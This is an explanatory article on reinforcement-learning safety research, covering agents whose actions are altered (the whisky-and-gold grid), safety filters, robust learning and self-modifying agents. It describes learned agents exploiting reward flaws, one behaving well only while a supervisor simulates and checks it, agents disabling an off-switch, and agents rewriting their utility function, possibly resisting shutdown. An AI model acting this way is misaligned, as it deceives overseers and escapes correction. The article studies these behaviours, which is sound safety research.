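The error is in a step of the proof that assumes two sets of Q-values always lead to the same next action. The results for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa still hold, because the next action is eventually the best one and a standard argument fills the gap. The result for Empirical Sarsa also holds in the whisky example. There the update uses a weighted average of the best value in the next state and all the values in that state, with fixed weights. This average can't magnify an error in the estimates, and discounting shrinks the error, so exactly one solution exists.

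The same difficulty arises in performative reinforcement learning, where the rewards and transitions depend on the policy that a designer deploys. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods retrain the agent repeatedly until its policy is stable, but that policy is suboptimal. Stopping for 1 point is stable in this sense, although entering the room would earn more.

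### What the on-policy explanation missed

Without alterations, the action a policy picks is the action that happens, so "learning the value of the policy being followed" has one meaning. With an alteration, an agent could be said to follow either the intended policy or the executed one. Virtual Sarsa learns the value of the intended policy, and Empirical Sarsa learns the value of the executed policy.

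Virtual Sarsa counts as on-policy because it samples the next action from the agent's current policy rather than taking a maximum over actions. Yet it converges to the same values as Q-learning, which is off-policy, so it still drinks the whisky. Langlois and Everitt also classify evolution strategies as on-policy, and these optimise yet another objective. A designer therefore can't tell whether a rule will respond to an alteration just from knowing that it is on-policy.

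The 2017 experiment could hardly have revealed the difference between Virtual and Empirical Sarsa, because the agent's own code made the random moves, so they were part of the policy from which Sarsa sampled. Both versions would have drawn their next actions from the same distribution, and both should have learned to avoid the flask. They differ only when the randomness enters after the agent has handed over its policy.

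The 2017 finding still holds, but it depended on Rainbow Sarsa's updates using the moves the drunk agent actually made, not on the rule being on-policy.

### The small whisky grid

To test the theory, Langlois and Everitt built a version of the whisky and gold environment in which the random moves come from outside the agent. The grid is 4 cells wide and 2 high, and the state is a single number encoding the agent's position and whether it has drunk the whisky.

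On a grid this small, uniformly random moves would do the agent little harm, so the whisky was made more harmful. After a drink, the environment replaces 90% of the agent's actions with random ones biased away from the gold. A replacement move goes left or down with a probability of 40% each, and right or up with a probability of 10% each. An agent that intends to move right therefore does so with a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 and moves left with a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

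After training, Langlois and Everitt checked whether each policy was more likely to move towards the whisky or away from it at the first point where the agent had a choice.

| Algorithm | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | No |
| Evolution strategy | No |

All four results match the theory. The paper and its appendix give different training details, with 100 million steps and 15 runs in one and 10 million steps and 10 runs in the other. According to the appendix, all runs of the same algorithm ended in the same behaviour.

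The Virtual Sarsa result is the most informative because it separates the two explanations. Virtual and Empirical Sarsa used the same exploration rate (0.1), action selection method and learning rates. They differed in the source of the next action in the update, and only one of them drank. Keeping the exploration rate constant breaks one of the conditions for convergence, but Langlois and Everitt report that this didn't affect the final policies in their environments.

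The whisky in the experiment is strongly harmful, so the results can't show how precisely Empirical Sarsa accounts for a milder change to its policy. They also don't show that the two algorithms that avoided the whisky are safer overall, since both learned to disable a supervisor's off-switch.

### A supervisor who simulates the agent

The whisky grid doesn't distinguish Empirical Sarsa from the evolution strategy, because the agent makes its important choice before the alteration begins. Langlois and Everitt designed another environment, Simulation-Oversight, in which the three kinds of objective lead to three different policies.

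The agent first chooses whether to perform a task in reality or in a simulation, but it has a 10% chance of ending up in the other one. It can then complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. In reality, completing the task earns 2 points and exploiting the flaw earns 3. In the simulation, they earn 0 and 1 respectively. The agent can also abort, in which case it loses 3 points.

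When the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real agent to abort. The agent's action in reality therefore depends on what its policy would do in a different state.

Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, and every run of a given algorithm reached the same policy. The averages below follow from the rewards and the 10% chance, assuming no exploration.

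| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa value exploitation in reality at 3 points, although the supervisor almost always prevents it. They can learn this value because, with an exploration rate of 0.1, the simulated agent occasionally does something other than exploit, and the supervisor then lets the real agent act. The real agent exploits the flaw on about 6% of its visits to reality, which is enough for the Q-value to settle at 3. Forced aborts don't lower this value, because each abort updates only the value of aborting.

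Empirical Sarsa learns that entering reality leads to an abort, so it chooses the simulation. It never learns that the aborts depend on its behaviour in the simulation, where exploiting earns 1 point and completing earns nothing. The evolution strategy compares whole policies, so it learns that behaving well in the simulation leads to reward in reality, but it needed orders of magnitude more training data than the others.

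The first three algorithms happened to start with the honest policy because of how they broke ties between equal values. They earned close to 2 points per episode at first, but then learned policies that earned less, because their updates relied on an assumption that the environment violated.

A more general result explains why no value-based rule in the table found the best policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises 2021 work by Bell and colleagues on environments that depend directly on the agent's policy. They showed that value-based agents in such environments can converge only to "ratifiable" policies, roughly those whose actions still look best given that the agent follows them. The evolution strategy's policy isn't ratifiable, because exploiting the flaw in the simulation would earn 1 more point at that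 moment.

Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here despite their low scores. Both agents openly try to exploit the flaw, which shows the supervisor that the reward function is wrong. The evolution strategy behaves well only when the supervisor is checking, which hides the problem.

### Policy-gradient methods

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without first deriving it from Q-values. REINFORCE, a classic example, raises the probability of an action in proportion to the return that followed it:

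change in θ ∝ G ∇ log π(a | s)

θ stands for the policy's parameters and G for the return. On average, this update points towards higher reward if the agent drew a from π. In a MAMDP the observed action comes from P_A instead, so the update can point in the wrong direction.

Langlois and Everitt ran REINFORCE on the three-armed problem described above. On average, its final policies put a probability of 0.51 on the first arm and 0.49 on the second, for a reward of −0.54. This reward is slightly lower than Q-learning's and far lower than the evolution strategy's. They state that REINFORCE behaves differently from all the other algorithms they analysed and leave a precise account to future work. They did not report results for a policy-gradient agent on the whisky grid.

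Safety filters replace an agent's unsafe actions before they take effect. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) study filters that substitute the closest safe action. They compare agents that treat the filter as part of the environment with agents that treat it as part of their own policy. The two approaches have the same optimal values, and for one group of algorithms they also produce identical updates at every step of training. That group includes A2C, the agent that Leike and colleagues left out of the whisky test.

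A2C, an actor-critic method, learns a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic). The critic estimates the value of states from the rewards the agent receives after any alteration. The value of being drunk should therefore fall to what a drunk agent earns, as it does in Empirical Sarsa, so A2C should learn to avoid whisky when the environment imposes the random moves.

Soft actor-critic, another widely used method, should instead learn values that leave out the alteration, provided it stores the executed actions as its experience. Its critic estimates the value of state-action pairs, and its update draws the next action from the current policy, as Virtual Sarsa does.

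*Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) offers a weak test of this prediction. A language model adjusted the agent's actions for 3,000 steps while the agent learned to drive an underpowered car up a hill. Ordinary soft actor-critic never learned to climb it. The guided agent learned to rock the car back and forth and kept doing so after the guidance ended, so it had learned from the executed actions without coming to depend on the help. But the language model gave good advice, so the experiment can't show how the agent would value a state in which something makes its actions worse.

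A policy-gradient agent that accounts for an alteration may still not learn to stop triggering it. Markgraf and colleagues call one obstacle action aliasing. It occurs when a safety filter replaces many unsafe actions with the same safe one. These unsafe actions all earn the same reward, so an accurate critic that treats the filter as part of the environment gives them the same value. No gradient then moves the policy back towards the safe actions. In their simulated quadrotor example, the policy's chosen action was still outside the safe set after 50 updates.

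*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes a similar problem with filters that switch abruptly to a fallback controller. Once the filter takes over, the executed action no longer depends on the policy, so the agent learns little about how to avoid the next intervention. Drinking whisky has a similar but milder effect, because the agent still controls one move in ten.

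The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty whenever the filter intervenes. Markgraf and colleagues describe a common version that grows with the squared distance between the proposed action and the executed one, so that even a small move towards the safe set improves the agent's score. But the penalty changes the objective, because it gives the agent a reason to avoid interventions that don't lower its reward in the original task. The designer also has to decide how strong to make the penalty.

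Some agents learn from the task itself to avoid interventions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robot policies with the same safety filter they will have in deployment. The policies experience the consequences of each intervention during training and learn to avoid unnecessary overrides. This is compatible with the difficulties above if an override puts the robot in a worse position later, because that loss lowers the values of later states. If the replacement action works as well as the original, there is no such loss for the agent to learn from.

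## Treating the alteration as part of the world, and where that fails

To learn from experience, an agent must record which action led to each result. In Langlois and Everitt's experiments, the agent recorded the action that the environment executed, but it could instead record the action it intended. If a drunk agent then intends to move right but slips left, it records a move right that ended one cell to the left, as could happen on ice. Standard learning rules can learn to avoid ice, so they should also be able to learn to avoid the whisky.

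### Recording the intended action

Langlois and Everitt mention this option at the end of their experiments. They state, without testing it, that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa would then avoid the whisky. A short calculation supports this claim.

Let K(b | a, s) be the probability that the environment executes action b when the agent intends action a in state s. The probability of each next state after intending a is then

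P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b K(b | a, s) P_S(s′ | s, b)

This describes an ordinary Markov decision process in which the agent's actions are its intentions. Slips are part of how the environment responds to those actions, so nothing alters the actions the policy selects. Under the usual conditions for convergence, Q-learning converges to the optimal values of this process.

In the six-cell corridor, take a drunk agent in cell 4, next to the gold. With executed moves on record, Q-learning values a move to the right at 49. With intended moves on record, the same choice reaches the gold 32.5% of the time, leaves the agent in place 45% of the time and takes it back to cell 3 the other 22.5%. Being drunk is worth 41.6 in cell 4 and 33.9 in cell 3, so the value of intending to move right is

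−1 + 0.325 × 50 + 0.45 × 41.6 + 0.225 × 33.9 = 41.6

Working back along the corridor gives a value of 22 for being drunk in cell 1 and 26 for drinking. The detour is worth 43, so the agent takes it. Only the record has changed, and the update still uses the highest value in the next state, so the rule is still off-policy.

Recording intentions also helps an agent recover. Suppose an accident swaps its left and right controls. An agent that records executed moves learns, correctly, that moving right from cell 4 reaches the gold, so it intends to move right and the swapped controls take it left. Empirical Sarsa makes the same mistake because it ignores alterations at the current step. An agent that records intentions learns that intending to move left leads to the gold, and after some practice it performs as well as it did before the accident.

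Exploration becomes easier too, because an agent can always intend a blocked action and record what happened.

The designer has to decide which random moves count as part of the world. In the original whisky grid, the agent's own program makes both the drunken moves and the sober agent's exploratory moves. If the program recorded the greedy choice in both cases, the agent would never gather evidence about any other action. It should record the exploratory move when the agent is sober and the intended move when it is drunk, so the designer must know beforehand that the whisky is an alteration.

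The same choice determines how the agent responds to human control. An agent that records its intended actions learns to avoid both whisky and a supervisor's interruptions, because it treats both as hazards in the environment. Langlois and Everitt note that one algorithm can behave correctly in both cases only if the designer can choose which interventions count as part of the world.

Recording intentions works only if K exists, meaning that the chance of each executed action depends only on the state and the action intended there. No such K exists in the Simulation-Oversight environment, where a supervisor aborts the real task if the agent's policy would exploit the simulated one. Intending to exploit the real task therefore earns 3 points under one policy and loses 3 under another. A Q-learning agent that recorded its intentions would still exploit the simulation, because that earns 1 point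 and honest work there earns none. It would find that entering reality leads to an abort, so it would choose the simulation and average 0.6 points, the same as Empirical Sarsa and far below the evolution strategy's 2.7.

### Training against an imagined adversary

An agent that records its intentions can still learn from an alteration only after experiencing it. Two methods published in 2019 include possible loss of control in the learning objective, so that the agent can prepare for it.

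Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, train an agent as if an adversary sometimes interfered with its actions. In the probabilistic version, the adversary takes over with probability α at each step. If π is the agent's policy and π̄ the adversary's, the executed policy is

(1 − α) π(a | s) + α π̄(a | s)

The agent looks for the policy with the best worst case:

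max over π, min over π̄, of E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

In the noisy version, the adversary distorts every action but never takes over completely. If the agent chooses a and the adversary chooses ā, the environment executes (1 − α)a + αā. For example, if a robot chooses a force of 1, the adversary chooses −1, and α is 0.1, the force applied is 0.8 on every step. In the probabilistic version, it would be 1 on nine steps out of ten, on average, and −1 on the rest. Tessler and colleagues compare probabilistic interference to a sudden push, and noisy interference to a constant force, such as the effect of a robot being heavier than expected.

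The two versions also differ in theory. In the probabilistic version, some deterministic policy is always optimal, and the adversary gains nothing from seeing the agent's policy before choosing its own. The agent can therefore treat the worst adversary as a fixed part of the world. In the noisy version, the best policy may have to be random, because an adversary that knows a deterministic policy can exploit it.

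Tessler and colleagues prove that their algorithm for the probabilistic version converges. It alternates between finding the agent's best reply to the current adversary and moving the adversary a fraction η of the way towards its own best reply. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error in the values by at most 1 − η + γη, which is below 1. The proof assumes exact calculation, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

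Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments on simulated robots using DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions. One network chose the agent's actions, another chose the adversary's, and a critic estimated the value of the two acting together. They tuned the method on a one-legged hopping robot, with five training runs per setting and 100 test episodes for each final policy. For the probabilistic version, they settled on α = 0.1 and ten agent updates for each adversary update.

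Tessler and colleagues then tested the trained policies on robots with different masses, and with some of the chosen actions replaced by random ones. Replacing actions at random is similar to the whisky's effect. On most of the robots, both versions did better than ordinary DDPG, even without any disturbance. But the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary DDPG at balancing a pole. They suggest that the settings tuned on the hopping robot may not suit this task, or that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn the task at all.

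In the earlier experiments, the adversary acted in the simulator during training, so the agent's data included its interference. Tessler and colleagues also tested off-policy learning with the adversary left out of the data and used only in the updates. The noisy version kept most of its advantage, but the probabilistic version needed the adversary in the data as well, probably because a sudden push takes a robot into positions it would otherwise never visit. Without pushes, the critic has no data about them.

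### Learning for an attack that has not happened

Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, make a smaller change to the learning rule. They assume that an attacker will take control in the next state with probability κ and choose the action with the lowest Q-value. The value of the next state becomes

V(s′) = (1 − κ) max_b Q(s′, b) + κ min_b Q(s′, b)

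and Q-learning uses this in place of the maximum alone. They call the resulting rule Q(κ). If the best action in the next state is worth 40, the worst is worth 10 and κ is 0.1, the next state is worth 37. With a reward of −1 and no discounting, the target is 36, where ordinary Q-learning would use 39.

The attacker doesn't need its own table, because its preferences are the agent's with the sign reversed. The agent also doesn't have to experience an attack during training, which matters for a machine like the Mars rover that might not survive its first accident. The designer's estimate of κ replaces that experience.

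Klima and colleagues prove that Q(κ) converges for any fixed κ, and converges to the ordinary optimal values if κ shrinks to zero. They also define an on-policy version based on Expected Sarsa, which averages over the next actions instead of sampling one. They prove that this version converges when the exploration rate is fixed. It is an open question whether it also converges when exploration fades while κ stays fixed.

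They tested both rules on the cliff-walking grid from Sutton and Barto's textbook, where each move loses 1 point and stepping off the cliff loses 100 and sends the agent back to the start. Their other test, Puddle World, has the same penalties, but two agents steer one robot, each controlling one axis of movement. The agents trained for 100,000 episodes without attacks and then faced 50,000 test episodes in which an attacker took over with a probability between 0.001 and 0.2 in each state. κ matched the true attack probability.

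On the cliff, the new rules did well but in some cases no better than Sarsa or Expected Sarsa. Klima and colleagues attribute this to the small number of safe, high-reward routes on that grid. In Puddle World, where routes differ more in safety and reward, Q(κ) was the best method across the whole range. Even with attacks in only one state in a thousand, it found a route as short as Q-learning's but further from the puddles. When the true attack rate differed from the κ used in training, the new rules still beat the older ones in most cases.

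*Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) cites Tessler and colleagues' method.

### Does planning for a loss of control keep the agent from the whisky?

In the experiments on both methods, the chance of losing control didn't depend on what the agent did. The agent could only prepare for interference, for instance by keeping away from a cliff edge. With the whisky, however, the agent's own action causes the loss of control.

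A constant κ doesn't solve that problem. In the corridor, suppose Q(κ) assumes a 10% chance of attack in every cell, whether the agent is drunk or sober. The agent then expects the walk from the whisky to the gold to take about 5 steps instead of 4, so it values drinking at 49. The detour is worth at most 43, even without attacks. The agent drinks because it doesn't expect drinking to reduce its control.

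The general form of Klima and colleagues' rule can represent the difference. It allows any number of possible controllers σ, each with its own probability in each state:

V(s) = Σ_σ p(σ | s) Σ_a σ(a | s) Q(s, a)

For the whisky, the designer can specify that the agent is always in control while sober, and that while the agent is drunk, a controller that picks moves at random takes over with probability 0.9. The formula then gives the correct values, 22 for being drunk in cell 1 and 26 for drinking. Tessler and colleagues similarly mention that α could vary with the state.

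| Learner | What the designer has to provide | Value of drinking |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with executed moves on record | Nothing extra | 50 |
| Q-learning with intended moves on record | A record of each intention | 26 |
| Q(κ) with an attack risk of 0.1 everywhere | The overall risk | 49 |
| Klima and colleagues' general rule, with random moves in drunk states | The risk and the kind of interference in each state | 26 |

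The kind of interference matters as much as its frequency. An attacker that always moves the agent away from the gold can make the walk last 28 steps by taking half the moves, whereas random interference has to take nine moves in ten to make it last that long. If the designer plans for such an attacker but the whisky only randomises moves, the agent will refuse drinks that are worth taking, because it will switch to the detour at an exploration rate of about 0.34 instead of 0.65.

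An off-policy rule can be as robust as an on-policy one to alterations like the whisky, at least when the agent stores a separate value for each state and action. Leike and colleagues had left this question open in 2017. An agent using Q-learning can discover the harm from experience if it records its intended actions, and the general rule lets it allow for the harm beforehand. However, neither 2019 paper tested its method on the whisky grid. Off-policy training also failed for Tessler and colleagues' probabilistic version, which suggests that the result won't automatically carry over to neural networks.

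Neither solution needs an agent that predicts its own behaviour, but both need a designer who has anticipated the alteration. To apply the general rule to the whisky, the designer must know which states have been altered and what the altered agent does in them, which is much of what a self-model would contain.

### When the environment responds to probabilities

Langlois and Everitt's inverting bandit has three arms, which pay 1, 0 and −1. The environment executes arm a with a probability proportional to exp(−3π(a)), where π(a) is the probability the agent's policy gives that arm, so the executed action depends on the whole policy rather than on a single intended action.

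If the policy chooses the first arm with certainty, the three weights are exp(−3) = 0.05, exp(0) = 1 and exp(0) = 1. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the executed probabilities in the first row below, and the same arithmetic works for any policy:

| Intended probabilities | Executed probabilities | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (Q-learning and both Sarsas) | 0.02, 0.49, 0.49 | −0.46 |
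| 0.51, 0.49, 0 (REINFORCE, on average) | 0.15, 0.16, 0.69 | −0.54 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.49, 0.02, 0.49 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.46 |
| 0.02, 0.33, 0.65 (evolution strategy, on average) | 0.65, 0.26, 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 (the best policy, to two decimal places) | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.58 |

The best policy gives the best arm zero probability. It puts two thirds of its probability on the worst arm, which makes that arm unlikely to be pulled after the alteration. It puts the remaining third on the middle arm, because putting everything on the worst arm would leave the middle arm as likely as the best one. The evolution strategy came close to this policy. REINFORCE ended close to the worst policy, which puts two thirds on the best arm and one third on the middle arm, and earns −0.58.

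Q-learning's Q-values are accurate in this problem. Executing the first arm does earn 1 point, and the agent observes this each time. But the agent then wrongly assumes that giving an arm a higher probability makes the environment more likely to execute it.

Recording intentions doesn't correct this mistake. The environment draws the executed arm from a distribution that depends only on the agent's probabilities, so the arm the agent intended on that occasion doesn't affect which arm is executed. Under any fixed policy, all three intentions earn the same average reward, and the agent has no reason to prefer one.

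Langlois and Everitt say that a designer can treat an alteration as part of the world if the only part of the policy that affects it is the action probabilities in the current state. The inverting bandit meets this condition only if the agent's "action" is the set of all three probabilities. The agent would then need to learn a value for each of the infinitely many possible mixtures of arms, so Q-learning would be comparing whole policies, much as an evolution strategy does.

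### A problem that Empirical Sarsa cannot solve

Empirical Sarsa needs an intended policy that picks the action with the highest Q-value, and Q-values that are correct for the executed policy. Langlois and Everitt give an example in which no intended policy and Q-values meet both conditions.

The example has one state, three actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 1 earns 2 points and ends the episode, action 2 loses 2 points and ends it, and action 3 earns 1 point and returns the agent to the same state. The environment alters the agent's behaviour only when the policy chooses action 3 with certainty, in which case the environment executes action 2 instead.

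Actions 1 and 2 are always worth 2 and −2, so a policy that picks the best action never picks action 2. It must choose action 3 with some probability α and action 1 with probability 1 − α. If α is below 1, the environment doesn't interfere, and the value of action 3 satisfies

Q(3) = 1 + 0.9 [ (1 − α) × 2 + α Q(3) ]

Collecting the terms in Q(3) gives

Q(3) = (2.8 − 1.8α) / (1 − 0.9α) = 2 + 0.8 / (1 − 0.9α)

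(The paper's closed form omits the discount factor in one place, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.) The last term is always positive, so action 3 is worth more than the 2 points from action 1. Its value is 2.8 when α is 0 and approaches 10 as α approaches 1. The agent should therefore choose action 3 with certainty.

When it does, the environment executes action 2 in the next round. Action 3 is then worth 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, less than action 1, so the agent should choose action 1. But if it chooses action 1 with certainty, α is 0 and action 3 is better again, so no value of α is consistent with the choice it leads to.

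Scoring whole policies doesn't fully solve the problem either. The policy's average return is (2 − α) / (1 − 0.9α), which also approaches 10 as α approaches 1, but drops to −2 at α = 1. For any α below 1, a slightly higher α that is still below 1 gives a better return, so no best policy exists.

This example also shows how an alteration can stay hidden during training. Suppose the agent explores on 10% of steps, choosing among all three actions at random. Its policy never picks action 3 with certainty, so the environment never interferes. Empirical Sarsa then learns a value of 6.25 for action 3. If the designer switches off exploration when training ends, the agent picks action 3 with certainty for the first time, and the environment executes action 2 instead.

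### What value-based learners can converge to

The failure above depends on a sudden change at α = 1. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study a broad class of environments that respond directly to the agent's policy, mostly without such jumps. Their opening example is a self-driving car. If it drives cautiously on a few randomly chosen days, other drivers don't notice and the roads are safer. But if it is known to be cautious every day, other drivers start cutting in front of it.

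Bell and colleagues prove that value-based learners can converge only to ratifiable policies, which take only the best available actions given the policy itself. The proof assumes that the learner increasingly chooses the actions with the highest Q-values, and that its Q-values become accurate whenever its policy settles down. Q-learning, Sarsa and Expected Sarsa meet the second assumption in problems without jumps, if they explore forever and use suitable learning rates.

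The proof is, in outline, by contradiction. Suppose the agent settles on a policy under which some other action would earn more. Since it keeps exploring, it eventually learns that the other action is better and changes its policy, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled.

A ratifiable policy can still be a poor one. Bell and colleagues take their main example from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. An agent faces an open box and a closed box, and can take either the closed box alone or both. The open box always contains 5 points. The closed box contains 10 points if a predictor expects the agent to leave the open box, and nothing otherwise. In their version, the predictor knows the policy's probabilities. If the agent leaves the open box with probability p, the predictor fills the closed box with probability p.

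For a given policy, taking only the closed box earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5. Taking both is always better by 5 points, so the only ratifiable policy always takes both. But the average reward of the policy as a whole is

p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

which is highest when the agent never takes the open box. A Q-learning agent that keeps exploring can only settle on the policy that earns 5, although another earns 10. An agent that stopped exploring early could remain at 10, because it would never discover the extra 5 points in the open box.

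In other problems, the agent never settles on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities, and Death goes to each city with the probability that the agent's policy assigns to that city. The agent earns 10 points if it avoids Death. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, picks each city half the time and earns 5 points on average. An agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value, apart from a shrinking share of exploratory moves, never mixes evenly, so its policy can't converge.

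Softmax agents can do better because they choose actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with their Q-values. The temperature setting controls how strongly they favour the action with the highest Q-value. Bell and colleagues tested these agents on a variant of Death in Damascus in which the best policy goes to Aleppo two thirds of the time. The agents reliably found this policy when the temperature fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which learning pushes a softmax agent away from the only ratifiable policy, and they proved that the agent's policy almost surely never converges.

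A ratifiable policy provably exists whenever rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy. This guarantee doesn't cover Langlois and Everitt's example, because the environment's behavior changes abruptly when α goes from just below 1 to exactly 1.

The inverting bandit has no jump, but ratifiability doesn't help there either. If the agent records executed arms, only the policy that always intends the first arm is ratifiable, and it earns −0.46. If the agent records intended arms, all intentions earn the same under any given policy, so every policy is ratifiable and the theorem rules out none of them.

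Bell and colleagues suggest that the agent learn to predict reward as a function of its policy, instead of learning a value for each action. In principle, this would avoid these failures, because the agent could compare policies without assuming that the environment stays the same when its policy changes. They leave open whether the approach is practical.

### Environments that simulate the agent

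*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, lets the environment run a copy of the agent and so respond to what the agent would do in a situation that never occurs. This is more general than Bell and colleagues' class, in which the imagined situation can differ from the real history only in the latest observation.

In an environment called Tempting Button, the agent sees a button on a quarter of its turns. Pushing the button earns 1 point, and leaving it alone loses 1. On the other turns, the agent's action has no effect, and the environment simulates what the agent would have done if there had been a button. The real agent loses 1 point if the simulated agent pushes the button and gains 1 point if it doesn't.

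If the agent pushes with probability p, its average reward per turn is

0.25 (2p − 1) + 0.75 (1 − 2p) = 0.5 − p

An agent earns 0.5 if it never pushes the button and −0.5 if it always does. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard agents for 100,000 steps with five random seeds each. Q-learning averaged −0.45, DQN −0.47 and A2C −0.50. PPO did best at −0.24, which corresponds to pushing the button about three quarters of the time.

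Each of these agents correctly learns that pushing a visible button is better than not pushing it. Its actions on the other turns have no effect on the reward, so it finds nothing to improve there. Recording intended actions would make no difference, because the environment never changes an action.

Alexander and colleagues argue that an agent could hardly discover the pattern without considering what it would do if it saw a button. That is probably too strong, because an evolution strategy could compare a policy that usually pushes the button with one that seldom does, and find that the second earns more, without representing its own hypothetical behaviour. Their argument is more convincing for agents that learn a separate value for each action, and for large problems in which an agent can't try out enough whole policies.

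They also prove that two agents can behave identically in every ordinary environment and still earn different rewards in one that simulates them. In the proof, both agents always choose action A. The environment simulates what each would do after choosing B, which their real behaviour can't show because neither ever chooses it. The agent that would go back to A receives 1 point, and the agent that would choose B again receives nothing.

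To help agents in such environments, Alexander and colleagues propose a "reality check". Before acting, the agent tests whether it would have taken all the actions in its apparent history. If not, it repeats a single fixed action from then on. The check never changes what the agent does in reality, but it makes a simulated copy predictable in any history the agent could not have produced. They argue informally that this makes some of their environments easier to learn, and report experiments that seem to support this. The check can't help in Tempting Button, because the simulated history there contains only actions the agent really took.

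## Building a self-model into the agent

The methods in the previous section needed the designer to foresee the alteration. Everitt and colleagues consider the extreme case of such foresight, an agent that knows which policy will be in charge after each action it could take. They prove that such an agent makes only harmless changes to itself, provided it also judges the future by its current goals. If either condition fails, an agent can be optimal by its own standard and still perform arbitrarily badly.

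### Actions that choose the next policy

Each action in the model pairs a move in the world with the name of the policy for the next step. Computer programs are a natural choice of names, with an interpreter that turns each program into a policy. Some policies must go unnamed, because a policy has to respond to histories that contain names, and there are always more such policies than names.

In a second version of the model, the action specifies the next utility function instead, and the agent then follows a policy that is optimal for that function. In both versions, utility lies between 0 and 1 at each step, so with a discount factor of γ, an agent's total discounted utility is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

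The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's powers by letting it make any modification at any step. Everitt and colleagues reason that if an agent doesn't harm itself under these conditions, it also won't when it has fewer opportunities to do so.

They define two ways of predicting what an agent will do. If it starts with policy π₁ and has policy πₜ at step t, the probability of its next action after history h is

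realistic: P(aₜ | h) = πₜ(aₜ | h)

ignorant: P(aₜ | h) = π₁(aₜ | h)

Both predictions use the same beliefs about how the environment responds. Suppose a policy plays ten good chess moves, and the tenth also installs a program that resigns every game. The realistic prediction includes the resignations, while the ignorant prediction has the good moves continuing as if the new program never ran.

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by the realistic prediction, scored with the utility function it started with.

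### Three ways to value an action

An agent that can change its policy or its goals needs a rule for comparing futures in which it has done so. Everitt and colleagues compare three such rules. Let h′ be the history after the agent takes action a and observes the result:

hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u_next(h′) + γ V^π(h′) ]

ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[ u_now(h′) + γ V^π(h′) ]

realistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u_now(h′) + γ V^π_next(h′) ]

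Here u_now is the agent's present utility function, which stays fixed throughout the calculation, and u_next is its utility function after the action. The policy under evaluation is π, and π_next is the policy that the action installs. Under the hedonistic rule, the agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then. Under the ignorant rule, it uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions. Under the realistic rule, it also uses its present utility function, but bases its calculation on the policy that will actually choose its actions.

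The paper's main example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types moves such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the board, along with a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

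An example with invented numbers shows how the rules differ. Suppose good play earns 0.6 per move on average, an agent that no longer cares which move it makes earns 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9. As in the model, the agent can make a good chess move and modify itself in the same step.

| Value function | Carrying on | Using the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
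| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

Carrying on is worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6 under every rule. The realistic value of the bug is 0.6 for the current move plus 0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9 for the careless moves that follow, a total of 1.5.

### Why a hedonistic agent rewrites its goal

The value of any future is at most 1 / (1 − γ), and an agent whose utility is always 1 reaches this maximum. A policy that keeps setting the utility function to 1 is therefore optimal under the hedonistic rule, whatever else it does in the world (Theorem 14 in the paper).

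The hedonistic formula above also leaves out changes of policy, but including them would not help. Everitt and colleagues note that an equivalent theorem holds for a hedonistic agent that predicts its later behaviour accurately. Such an agent can foresee that it will play terrible chess, but also that it will score terrible chess as 1. A self-model therefore does not protect an agent that judges the future by the goals it will have then.

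In the worst case, the modified agent's only goal is to survive so that it can keep collecting its maximum utility, which could make it hard to stop. In milder cases, it is indifferent to being shut down. The paper doesn't establish which conditions lead to which outcome.

### Why an ignorant agent may damage itself

Theorem 15 compares two policies that differ only in the successor they install after one particular history. Under the ignorant rule, both policies have the same value, because the original policy chooses every later move in the predicted future and the successor never acts. The theorem also assumes that utilities, beliefs and policies don't depend on the record of past modifications, so the choice of successor can't affect the prediction in any other way.

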